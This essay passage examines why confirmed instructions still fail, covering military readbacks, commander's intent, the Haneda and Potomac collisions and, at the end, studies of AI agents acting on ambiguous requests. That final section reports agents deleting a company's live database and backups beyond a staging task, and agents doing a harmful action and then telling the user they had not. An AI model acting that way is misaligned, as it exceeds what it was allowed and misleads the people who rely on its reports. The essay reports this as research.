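| 3. Distance | 8.2 nautical miles | No |
| 4. Target's height above sea level | 1,450 feet | **Yes** |
| 5. What the target is | Two mortars in a tree line | No |
| 6. Where it is | NK 4170 2635 | **Yes** |
| 7. How the controller will mark it | White smoke | No |
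| 8. Nearest friendly troops | South, 900 metres | No |
| 9. Way out | Left turn, back to Nickel | No |
| Restrictions | Attack on a heading between 080 and 110 | **Yes** |

The crew repeat the limits on the attack and the numbers used to aim the weapon. Here the limits keep the aircraft flying roughly parallel to the friendly troops, so a bomb that falls short or long should miss them. If the pilot hears "4710" for "4170", his readback puts the target 5.4 kilometres too far east, and the controller can stop him.

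Leaving the other lines out of the readback keeps the exchange short, and the crew can check some of them by looking for the smoke or the tree line. But a pilot who mishears line eight as "north, 900 metres" can carry on without the controller finding out. The items chosen for readback have varied. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Close Air Support*, an older manual, reproduces a NATO brief with ten mandatory items, lettered A to J, and marks only some of them, including A, D and H, for mandatory readback. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, in the edition that replaced one from 2009, explains when a controller may shorten the first three lines.

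The source the crew read from also matters. If they read the coordinates back from a notepad and then mistype them into the bomb's guidance system, the bomb will go to the wrong place even though the readback was correct. Reading the coordinates back from the targeting display would expose the typing mistake, as reading from the crew's own sheet did for Anderson's train orders.

No well-known study has used recordings to examine these readbacks, as studies of air traffic control have. The civilian figures are therefore the closest guide to how often a controller might miss a wrong coordinate, though a controller directing a bomb near his own position has more reason to listen carefully.

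### Authentication

A crew can't verify who they are talking to by readback alone, because an enemy with a captured radio could send coordinates and confirm the readback as smoothly as a real controller. Armed forces therefore use authentication, in which one side sends a challenge based on a secret table and the other must give the matching reply.

In the NATO check-in briefs that the U.S. Marine Corps manual reproduces, the aircraft's crew give their call sign and mission number and then authenticate before anyone mentions a target. The check-in ends there in hostile surroundings, but in safer ones the crew also list their weapons, their position and how long they can stay.

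Authentication establishes who sent an order, but not what the order means or whether its numbers are right, because a genuine controller can pass every challenge and then send the wrong coordinates.

### A battery change near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, a B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a hilltop north of Kandahar, Afghanistan. American special forces were there with Afghan allies and Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader that day. The Defense Department's news report from that day, *Two U.S. Troops Die in 2nd 'Friendly Fire' Accident* (Rhem, 2001), confirmed that the bomb had landed near American troops but gave no cause.

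The Los Angeles Times later reconstructed the events in *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai*. A commander wanted air strikes on Taliban fighters on the ridges across a river. An Air Force controller worked out the distance to them and radioed coordinates to the bomber, but he had changed the batteries in his satellite positioning device and had not re-entered the target. The device automatically displayed its own location after a battery change, so he sent the crew his own position.

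The bomb killed three Americans. The Pentagon at first reported six Afghan deaths, but local fighters and Karzai's brother put the number at about 25. Defence officials gave the account of the battery change anonymously while the military was still investigating. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire* gave the same cause in 2014, though it said the device itself transmitted the position to the bomber.

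Neither account mentions a readback. If the crew did read the coordinates back, they would have repeated exactly what the controller had sent. Unlike the grid operator who says "sixteen" for breaker fifteen, the controller probably never knew the right coordinates by heart, so he would have checked the readback against the device, which showed the same wrong numbers.

Catching the error would have required information from a source other than the device. The controller could have plotted the coordinates on a map, or asked how far they were from where he stood. The crew could have compared them with a friendly position received separately. Line eight of the nine-line brief would not have been enough, because it gives the friendly troops' position relative to the target, so if the target is wrong, their position appears wrong too.

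### Commander's intent

Suppose a battalion commander tells a captain, "Take the bridge at Arden by five, so that the supply convoy can cross at six." The captain repeats the order word for word. He reaches the river at four and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge, but there is a shallow crossing a mile upstream. He secures the crossing if he has understood why the commander wanted the bridge, but if he has understood only the task, he may guard the ruins or halt and ask for orders.

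The reason for taking the bridge is part of the commander's intent, which covers the purpose of an operation and the situation the commander wants at its end. The idea goes back to the German army of the early nineteenth century, whose leaders gave subordinates wide freedom because they expected battle to be confused. The US Army added it to its doctrine in 1982. Under its 1993 operations manual, commanders were to keep the statement of intent concise and make sure that leaders two levels below understood it and could keep working towards the goal when the plan no longer applied.

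Repeating an order word for word can't show whether a captain understands its purpose. He could repeat "so that the supply convoy can cross at six" perfectly and still not see that another crossing would do. Those words also don't specify whether he should accept heavy losses to be on time, or whether an hour's delay would matter. To find out how he would handle such questions, the commander has to ask him to explain or give him a case to decide.

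Sometimes the requester's statement is the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 written intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. In one of the long ones, from a training exercise, a brigade commander mostly told each unit what to do, which left them little guidance if those tasks became impossible. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify one unit's mission, he answered with some frustration that if the unit got it wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. His answer was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the one he had written, and a readback would not have produced it, because it would only have repeated the original.

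### Confirmation brief, back-brief and rehearsal

Armies ask subordinates to explain an order at several points between receiving it and carrying it out. The table shows the steps the captain goes through, as the US Army usually teaches them.

| Practice | When | Question it answers | What the commander might hear or see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation brief | Straight after the order | Does he understand the task and its purpose? | "I'm to get the convoy a way across by six. The bridge is the obvious one." |
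| Back-brief | After he has had time to plan | How does he intend to do it? | "One platoon wades across upstream and takes the far end first." |
| Rehearsal | After the other units have planned too | Do the plans work together? | Two companies walk through their moves and meet on the same road at four. |

A confirmation brief can catch a misunderstanding before a captain spends hours planning around it, but it can't reveal a bad method because he hasn't chosen one yet. A back-brief shows his method while the commander can still change it. Some AI agents now do something similar when they present a plan and wait for the user's approval. But a back-brief on how to take a bridge won't cover what the captain will do if there is no bridge, unless the commander asks.

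In practice, the terms "confirmation brief" and "back-brief" overlap. Marine Corps University's *8-22 Confirmation Brief* places the confirmation brief after the planners have handed over and drilled the plan, to give the senior commander last-minute feedback. Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose* includes in this brief how subordinates intend to accomplish the mission, which the Army would put in a back-brief. The Marine version also lets the commander's staff look for gaps in their own plan and conflicts with the subordinates' plans, since a subordinate's odd explanation may mean that the order needs correcting.

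A rehearsal checks how the units' plans fit together. A captain who explains his orders back to the commander can't show this, because he knows only his own part. During Israel's Sinai campaign of 1956, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target, a route and 48 hours, and told them not to signal for reinforcements. Each could have explained that order correctly, but at one point an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later recognized that he had left too little coordination between them.

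Barnes, Henne and Antal describe in *Brigade Rehearsals* how to run a rehearsal at the National Training Center, a US Army training area in the California desert. They want an "almost immediate" back-brief after the order, when others would hold a confirmation brief. The rehearsal comes later, once subordinates have had at least a third of the available time to plan. Most brigades at the centre use a scale model of the terrain, sometimes large enough to walk across. A proficient brigade needs one to two hours for the rehearsal.

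The brigade's second-in-command runs the session. An intelligence officer moves the enemy and should play it as "resolute, but not invincible". As each event occurs, the commanders concerned go to their places on the model, act out what their units will do, and where possible give the reports they expect to send. Someone writes down every change, since each one amends the order. After reaching the intended end state, they go back to the first point where the commander might change the plan, assume he has done so, and fight the battle again from there.

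That second run comes closer than a back-brief to testing whether the commanders understand the intent, because they have to act on a situation the basic plan did not describe. But it covers only the changes the staff thought of, so it leaves out surprises such as a blown bridge that nobody expected.

The commander can also use the occasion to explain his thinking. In the U.S. Army's *Synchronizing Operations in Time, Space, Purpose*, a commander compares his defence to an American football team protecting its quarterback, with one mountain as the centre and a line of foothills as the guard. His subordinates then fight out the plan in real time. They learn from the comparison what each position is for, which can help them improvise if one gives way.

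### Decisions after a surprise

In the most directly relevant study, Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, examined whether subordinates in four active-duty battalions would do what their commander wanted when the plan broke down. The standard account is Shattuck and Woods (2000), *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*.

Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent. His four company commanders then had a week to write theirs, and they briefed their plans back to him. The company commanders thought this was an exercise in writing orders, but the battalion commanders knew that the study was about intent.

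An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from carrying out their missions, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide them in both situations. Each battalion commander described what he expected each company commander to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the two matched.

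| How to count a match | Episodes | Share of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander called it a match | 17 | 53% |
| Leaving out three that matched only by coincidence | 14 | 44% |
| Also leaving out three in which the decisions differed substantially | 11 | 34% |

The researchers preferred the last figure. The three coincidences clearly should not count, because those company commanders misread their information and happened to arrive at the expected decision. The other three are more debatable. The battalion commanders accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines", and intent is supposed to leave room for different methods. On that view, 44% is the fairest figure. But these commanders may also have judged the answers generously, much as air traffic controllers can hear the readback they expect.

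All four battalions had held back-briefs, yet the decisions matched in about half of the episodes at best. So a back-brief that satisfies the commander doesn't guarantee that he and his subordinate will agree once something unexpected happens. The study can't show whether the back-briefs helped, because every battalion held them. Without them, even fewer decisions might have matched.

The sample was also small, with 32 episodes from 16 company commanders under four superiors. Even if every episode were independent, 17 matches out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The investigator had designed the surprises to make officers rely on intent, so the rate is weak evidence of what happens when the plan holds. A mismatch was not necessarily a mistake, since the standard was the superior's expectation rather than the result of a battle.

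Company commanders who matched their superior had referred to his statement of intent, and most who did not match him had ignored it. Some of those who ignored it put off acting until they had more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission although events next to them threatened the whole battalion. One chose a move he did not have time for. In some cases the two officers disagreed about the meaning of a standard term such as "delay", a misunderstanding that repetition would hide completely. How long the officers had worked together, from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

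Units can use the same method for training. A staff officer writes three to five unexpected events, and the commander explains on video what he would expect each subordinate to do. The subordinates record their own answers separately, and then they all watch the recordings together. Because the commander answers first, he can't persuade himself that he agrees with whatever he hears. Army researchers later tried a short scenario exercise of this general kind with 166 soldiers in 49 teams, and reported that the teams' interpretations of their commander's intent had moved closer together after two hours. They did not measure how the teams performed in the field.

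### What trainers have observed

Most other evidence comes from instructors at training centres. Barnes and colleagues say, without giving figures, that how a unit conducts a rehearsal predicts its performance "somewhat reliably", and that matters the commanders gloss over often cause the operation to fail. An organized brigade would probably rehearse and fight well, so this pattern would not show that rehearsing caused the success.

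Trainers have long complained that units hold a back-brief and call it a rehearsal. *Backbriefs*, an appendix to an older Army manual for commanders who use artillery, warns that back-briefs uncover fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals, and that many units hold only back-briefs. Army terminology has not helped, because the staff officers' guide listed the back-brief as one of four types of rehearsal, according to Army Sustainment (2014).

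The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects observations from exercises, listed 17 problems with rehearsals between late 1994 and early 1997. Artillery rehearsals were a recurring example. Subordinate units often arrived without having seen the overall plan for artillery fire, so the session was spent explaining the plan rather than testing it. In other rehearsals, the brigade's staff recited the plan, but the observers never said what would trigger their call for fire or where they would be. The trainers judged that such sessions generally added little to anyone's understanding.

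In each of these cases, the officers whose understanding needed checking were listening rather than speaking. Listening to a briefing is as weak evidence of understanding as a pilot's answer of "roger". Some units also spent so long building the model, or discussing every function at every phase, that they never reached the assault on the objective, which was the part they most needed to practise. The list covers only faults, so it can't show how often rehearsals went well, and it doesn't compare the units' later results.

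Defense One's *'Moneyball' for gun crews* (2024) reports that a US Army division analysed its gun crews' results to find what predicted passing gunnery qualification at the first attempt. Communication within the crew during a rehearsal without live ammunition was a better predictor than the number of targets hit in practice, which officers had expected to matter most. This is a correlation from one division, and crews who have trained together for longer may both communicate and shoot better. The division planned to collect more data and improve its model.

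## Why can an instruction be confirmed and still be carried out wrongly?

A requester who hears the right reply usually stops thinking about that instruction. In two recent air accidents, a controller accepted a crew's reply and the crew then did something the controller had not intended. Communication was only part of the cause each time, but the recordings show how a readback can fail to catch a misunderstanding.

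### "Number one" at Haneda

On the evening of 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard turboprop was taxiing at Tokyo's Haneda airport with relief supplies for earthquake victims. Four departing aircraft were ahead of it. The controller wanted it to take off between two landings, so they sent it to taxiway C5, which joins the runway partway along. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) quotes the controller as saying, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is a marked line where aircraft stop before the runway. The first officer answered, "To holding point C5, JA722A. Number one, thank you."

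That readback was correct. The controller used "number one" to mean that the coast guard aircraft would be the next to take off, after a Japan Airlines jet had landed. The crew took the message as permission to enter the runway. Seven seconds after the readback began, the captain called for the checklist that coast guard crews run once they have that permission. The coast guard aircraft crossed the holding line, lined up on the runway and stood there for about 40 seconds until the jet landed and hit it. Five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft died. All 379 people on the jet escaped before fire destroyed it.

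The captain told investigators he remembered hearing "Runway 34R, line up and wait, you are number one". "Line up and wait" is the standard permission to enter a runway without taking off. He also remembered a take-off clearance, but the recordings contain neither. The crash may have affected his memory, although he gave a similar account by telephone soon afterwards. The checklist is better evidence because it shows he had misunderstood within seconds.

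"Number one" is only one of nine factors that JTSB considers likely to have contributed to the misunderstanding. The crew were late and in a hurry. They had not heard the controller clear the jet to land, because they were not yet on the tower's frequency. The captain also thought controllers had given his relief flight priority, which would explain why he was overtaking the queue, but the controller had chosen the order to space out the traffic.

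A second interim report, the JTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), adds the captain's fatigue and the possibility that the pilots never checked together for landing aircraft. The board plans further analysis and public hearings, so its account of the causes is provisional.

The misunderstanding alone would not have caused the collision. The controllers also failed to notice the aircraft on the runway, and the jet's crew did not see it in the dark until just before impact. A warning had been showing on the controllers' screens for more than a minute, but it made no sound, the tower had no rules for responding to it, and controllers distrusted it because it often appeared when there was no conflict.

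### "Pass behind" over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes two gaps in what the helicopter crew heard.

The jet had been approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, which would bring it across the helicopter's route. About two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling runway three three". The helicopter's recorder captured "for runway three three", without the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that he had the traffic in sight and requested visual separation, which makes the pilots responsible for seeing the other aircraft and keeping clear. The controller approved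 the request. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching from the south in darkness.

Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again reported the jet in sight and requested visual separation, and the controller approved it again.

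The instructor replied to the part of the message that reached him. His reply left out the instruction to pass behind, but it also made sense as a reply to the full message, and the controller was busy handling both airplanes and helicopters. If the controller had insisted on hearing "pass behind", he would have discovered that the instructor had not heard it. That might still not have prevented the collision, because the NTSB found that the instructor had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying the jet. A pilot who is watching the wrong airplane can read back "pass behind" correctly and then try to pass behind the wrong airplane.

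The NTSB mostly blames other failures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, had placed the helicopter route close to the approach to runway 33 and had not acted on evidence of the danger. The air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB also cites the crew's failure to keep visual separation and the tower team's workload, which contributed to incomplete traffic advisories and missing safety alerts.

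The helicopter was also above the maximum altitude for its route. About 15 minutes earlier, the crew had correctly read back the altimeter setting. But the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how inaccurate a working altimeter can be. The readback confirmed the number to set but could not reveal an error in the instrument.

### How a false confirmation arises

Both interpretations of the order at Haneda, to wait at C5 or to enter the runway there, led to the same readback and then to the same movements for almost a minute, until the aircraft reached the holding line. The controller checked the readback and watched the aircraft turn towards C5. Two seconds before the aircraft crossed the line, another air traffic facility asked the controller about the spacing of later arrivals, and the controller looked down at a screen to check. JTSB lists the correct readback among the likely reasons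 why the controller did not notice the aircraft entering the runway.

The Japanese rules had a standard phrase for telling pilots their landing order but none for their take-off order. Controllers numbered arrivals and departures separately, so an aircraft could be "number one" for take-off while another was about to land in front of it. A few minutes earlier, a controller had told the same crew to "hold short of runway 34L". The first officer read that back, and the two pilots confirmed it to each other. That instruction named the runway and prohibited entering it, whereas "taxi to holding point C5" left the pilots to infer both. A pilot who says "hold short of runway 34R" would find it harder to think he may enter it, though a single comparison can't prove that the wording made the difference.

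The Washington crew, by contrast, missed part of the message, and neither side knew. A sentence may still make sense with a word missing, as "for runway three three" did, so the crew has no reason to ask for a repeat. The controller knows what he said but can't tell which words were lost. The NTSB recommended that the FAA and its partners develop a way to alert controllers and crews when one transmission blocks another. Both sides would then know something was missing without having to work it out from the reply.

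People also use their expectations to fill gaps and resolve ambiguities. After the first officer's full readback at Haneda, the captain repeated only "number one" and "C5". He left out "holding point", the only words in the order that told him to stop. In Washington, the NTSB concluded that missing the information about the circling approach reinforced the crew's belief that the jet was no threat, and that this belief affected where they looked.

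The requester's expectations can also cause a misunderstanding. About 15 seconds before the Haneda collision, a controller at the radar facility saw the coast guard aircraft apparently entering the runway on his screen. He expected the jet to abandon its landing and asked the tower what was happening to it. The tower controller looked at the jet, saw a normal approach and did not understand the question. He would have known where to look if the radar controller had asked about the aircraft on the runway.

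Requesters can also miss their own mistakes because they hear what they expect to hear in the readback. In January 2001, a trainee controller told Japan Airlines flight 907 to descend when he meant flight 958. The crew of 907 read the instruction back accurately, but neither the trainee nor his supervisor noticed the wrong flight number. The two jets nearly collided, and people on board were injured when one swerved to avoid the other.

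Habit may make this worse. The Haneda crew read back eight instructions in 14 minutes of taxiing and misunderstood only the last. With that much practice, a pilot can repeat an order accurately without thinking about what it requires. The first officer said "to holding point C5" and about 12 seconds later started the checklist for entering the runway. But the pace of the radio calls doesn't show that habit was to blame, since a fully attentive first officer could have made the same mistake about "number one".

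A second person who hears the instruction can catch a misunderstanding before the requester does, if they are willing to question a senior colleague. At Tenerife in 1977, the flight engineer on the jet taking off asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway. The captain answered emphatically that it had, and the engineer did not question him further.

Rank is harder to blame in the two recent accidents. The Haneda first officer, who died, may have noticed that the checklist did not match the order, but the cockpit recording suggests agreement. The captain said "No problem" and the first officer replied "Yes, no problem!" The pilot flying the helicopter was taking her annual evaluation, and the instructor beside her reported the jet in sight. It would have been awkward for her to ask "Which one?", but nothing shows that she had any doubt.

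### How many misunderstandings are left over

A simple model shows how much a requester's attention can achieve. Let *m* be the share of instructions that receivers misunderstand or receive incompletely. Let *v* be the share of those misunderstandings that show in the readback, and *h* the share of the visible ones that the requester notices and corrects. The loop then catches *vh* of the misunderstandings, and the rate left over is

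*m*(1 − *vh*).

In an invented example, receivers misunderstand 100 of 10,000 instructions (*m* = 1%). The readback exposes 70 of those misunderstandings (*v* = 0.7), and requesters correct 63 of the 70 (*h* = 0.9). Of the 37 left uncorrected, requesters could have caught 7, and the other 30 had readbacks that sounded right.

| Change to the example | Left over per 10,000 instructions |
|---|---|
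| None | 37 |
| Requesters correct every visible misunderstanding (*h* = 1) | 30 |
| Receivers misunderstand half as many instructions (*m* = 0.5%) | About 19 |
| Every misunderstanding shows in the readback (*v* = 1) | 10 |

With these values, perfect listening would help least, but the ranking would change if requesters listened poorly. If they corrected only 30% of visible errors, as controllers did with wrong numbers in the 2003–04 approach recordings, 79 misunderstandings would remain, and perfect listening would remove 49 of them.

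The Haneda misunderstanding belongs with the 30, because the readback contained no error that the controller could have heard. The missing "pass behind" belongs with the 7, because the omission was noticeable in the reply. The instructor's failure to identify the right jet also belongs with the 30, because "in sight" sounds the same whichever airplane the pilot is looking at.

Nobody can determine *v* from the air traffic tapes, because the analysts would have scored the Haneda exchange as a correct readback. The tapes can be used to roughly estimate *h* and the rate of wrong readbacks, which is *m* multiplied by *v*. If 1% of readbacks are wrong, the true rate of misunderstanding could be 1.1% or 3%, depending on how many misunderstandings came with a correct readback.

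The formula also doesn't cover instructions that were wrong before anyone sent them, such as the coordinates given to the bomber near Kandahar in 2001, or anything that goes wrong after the loop has closed.

### Why better readbacks can make listening look worse

Changing either *v* or *h* often changes the other. Time pressure can lower both, because a hurried receiver gives a shorter reply, which exposes less, and a hurried requester pays less attention to it. Suppose that receivers misunderstand 100 instructions in quiet hours, when *v* and *h* are both 0.9, and another 100 in busy hours, when both are 0.5. The loop leaves 19 misunderstandings uncaught in the quiet hours and 75 in the busy ones. A hospital or control tower that measured its readbacks only in quiet hours would greatly overestimate its protection.

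Fuller replies can also expose misunderstandings that are harder to notice. A wrong number stands out more than a slightly odd plan. In the first example, suppose a fuller reply raises *v* from 0.7 to 0.9, but requesters notice only half of the 20 newly visible misunderstandings. They correct 73 out of 90, so *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.81 even though nobody is listening less carefully. The number left uncorrected falls from 37 to 27, rather than to the 19 the formula would give if *h* had stayed at 0.9.

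A longer reply may also tire the listener or delay the next message. It may raise *m* as well if receivers have to repeat more than they can remember, as the students on the grid showed. If mistakes become very rare, a requester who has heard a thousand correct readbacks may stop comparing the next one with what he meant. Lowering *m* could therefore reduce *h*, though neither accident investigation tested this.

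Remedies differ in which quantity they are likely to change most.

| Remedy | Main effect | How it might have applied |
|---|---|---|
| A standard phrase with one meaning | Lowers *m* | "Hold short of runway 34R", with a mention of the landing jet |
| An alert when transmissions block each other | Lowers *m* | The helicopter crew ask for the message again |
| A reply that states the next step | Raises *v* | "We'll line up at C5" would have exposed the Haneda misunderstanding |
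| Details that identify the object | Raises *v* | The instructor says where the jet is and which way it is turning |
| A short list of words the requester must hear | Raises *h* | The controller notices that "pass behind" is missing |
| Less work for the requester, or a second listener | Raises *h* | A separate controller handles the helicopters |

The third and fourth remedies require the receiver to add something that would differ if he had misunderstood. "Traffic in sight" fits any airplane, while "in sight, turning left towards runway 33" fits very few. Such replies take time, so they make most sense where two interpretations would lead to very different actions and the mistake would be hard to undo. A crew on its way to a runway could always say whether it intends to stop or enter, but it would gain little from explaining every turn between taxiways.

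### When confirmation makes the requester stop watching

After the readback, the controller at Haneda could still have caught the mistake by looking at the runway. A correct readback may weaken that later check if it reassures the requester. Suppose, again with invented figures, that requesters who get no readback watch closely and catch half of all misunderstood instructions in time to prevent harm. Then 50 of 100 misunderstandings are not caught in time. With readback as in the first example, 37 of 100 get past the loop. If the reassured requesters catch only three in ten of those, about 26 are not caught in time, so readback is still well worth having.

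The result reverses when the replies reveal little. With *v* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.5, the loop catches 15 misunderstandings and leaves 85. If requesters relax as much as before, about 60 go through, which is more than without any readback. Nobody has measured how much a correct readback relaxes the people who hear it. The JTSB suggests that this effect was one of eight likely factors at Haneda, but it has not yet determined how much each contributed.

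Automatic warnings are supposed to work even when the requester feels sure. After the accident, the authorities reportedly added a sound to the runway warning at Haneda, according to The Japan News' editorial on the investigation, *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026). A sound can alert a controller who is looking away from the screen, as the controller was in the last seconds before the collision, while watching the jet come in to land. But it does not reduce the false warnings that had led tower staff to disregard the silent version. The JTSB is now examining how the aviation authority introduced the system and whether it consulted the controllers who had to use it.

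## Do AI agents check what they were asked to do, and does checking help?

An air traffic controller who accepts a misleading readback may still catch the mistake by looking at the runway, but someone who gives a task to an AI agent often sees nothing until the agent reports that it has finished. By then it may have deleted a file or sent a payment, so it matters a lot what the agent checks before it acts. It can ask a clarifying question, show the user a plan, or restate the instruction and wait for confirmation. Most recent experiments study clarifying questions.

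### One flight, three mistakes

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The agent could search the reservations, open one and cancel it. In one version, the search listed two matches in its count but showed only one reservation, FR-5113. An agent that cancelled FR-5113 at that point might have cancelled a different Sophia Silva's flight.

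If the user also wants a new booking and writes, "Cancel Sophia Silva's flight and put her on a later one," the agent can go wrong in several ways.

| Mistake | What the agent does | What the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| It picks one reading | It cancels FR-5113, the reservation it can see. | The other reservation, FR-5832 |
| It invents a missing detail | It books the first flight the next morning, because "later" names no day. | A flight the same evening |
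| It acts on a partial confirmation | It asks, "Cancel FR-5832 and book the 7:15 for $180 more?" The user replies, "Yes, 5832 is hers," and the agent does both. | To hear about cheaper flights first |

In all of these cases, the instruction leaves something out, as with the drug orders in Milwaukee that didn't state a route. Researchers call such an instruction underspecified. Word-for-word repetition works well for a misheard breaker number, but it would catch little here because the agent receives the user's words exactly as typed.

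Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for when an agent may act, based partly on Clark and Schaefer's account of grounding. An instruction rests on assumptions, such as that only one reservation matches the name. For each assumption, the agent must check that it is true, ask the user about it and get an answer, or tell the user it is in doubt while the action can still be undone. The partial confirmation in the table doesn't meet this standard because the user confirmed which reservation to cancel but not the price of the new one.

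*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind at PocketOS, a company that supplied a system that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. The instruction did not confine the agent to that environment, and it deleted the company's live database and backups.

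### How often agents ask

Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of software tools. The tasks are routine, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release. Each has 32 wordings, which vary how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. The agents did not need permission for each command, but they could stop to ask the user a question.

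The team tested five combinations of a model and the software that passes it tasks and carries out its commands, using three models in all. The figures are shares of all runs.

| Software and model | Asked a question | Changed the wrong thing or went too far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 27.9% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 32.6% |
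| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 46.3% |

Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in Codex, its maker's own software, as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, and they recommend software that does. But the model overstepped equally often in both, so asking more often doesn't by itself mean fewer mistakes. It did exactly the right thing in 25.3% of runs in OpenCode and 15.5% in Codex, so the extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and unhelpful stops rather than wrong actions. Some of those correct actions may have been lucky guesses.

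Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the errors. When the instruction identified the target exactly, the agents acted in about 71% of runs, and 9.6% of those runs changed something the user had not meant. When it said only something like "the old one", they still acted in about 60% of runs, and 75.1% of those changed the wrong thing. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%).

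Two of the three models were small, inexpensive ones. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest available in spring 2026. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back on the other, which differs in a single respect, such as a missing detail. An agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

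Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5%. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have. Scores ranged from 34% to 69% on pairs with a missing detail and from 19% to 53% on pairs with an ambiguous action. Refusals and questions both count as holding back, so these figures don't show how often the agents asked.

Some agents noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back), the agent did the harmful thing and then told the user that it had not. In some tasks, the problem appeared only after work had begun, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had already shown the agent what was wrong. In Noisy-ToolBench, an earlier benchmark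 that Liu and colleagues review, agents made up missing values instead of asking for them.

A model may be able to recognize an ambiguity and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten language models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

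The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Many of the models also labelled clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity was just a tendency to answer "ambiguous" when someone raised the possibility. The models were also old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and they were answering questions rather than taking actions.

The newest models do better. Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents on the flight task and 15 similar tasks, and tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on selected versions of those tasks. The table shows how often they acted without asking when two records matched.

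| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, with no sign of a second | 79% | 93–100% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the count was two, the newest models always opened the second record and then never acted. Many of the earlier agents could report the count correctly if asked, yet acted on the record in front of them. Adding an instruction to do only what the user's words authorized cut that rate from 54% to 9%, but it also made most of them much less willing to act when there was only one record and nothing to ask about.

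The agents are not really to blame for the result in the first row. If the search output looks the same whether one record matches or two, no agent can ask more often when there are two. Zhao and colleagues prove this. In a simulated shop, they also added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The team then made the search tool require the customer's street and return an account only if the street matched. Agents completed almost as many tasks as they had with only one such customer, as long as users knew their street and gave it truthfully.

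### What each kind of check can show

A question, a plan and a restatement would each tell Sophia Silva's travel manager something different.

| Check | What the agent writes | What the user can catch | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "Two reservations match. Is hers FR-5113 or FR-5832?" | The wrong reservation | That "later" means tomorrow to the agent |
| Plan | "I'll cancel FR-5113, then book the first flight tomorrow." | The wrong day, and the wrong reservation if she knows the number | That a second reservation exists |
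| Restatement | "You want Sophia Silva's flight cancelled and a later one booked." | A wrong name or a missing task | Both guesses |

An agent must notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. A plan can reveal a guess the agent doesn't know it is making, just as a readback can reveal a mishearing, but the user has to spot the guess among the other steps. Good results from asking questions are therefore weak evidence that plans or restatements work.

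### Experiments with questions

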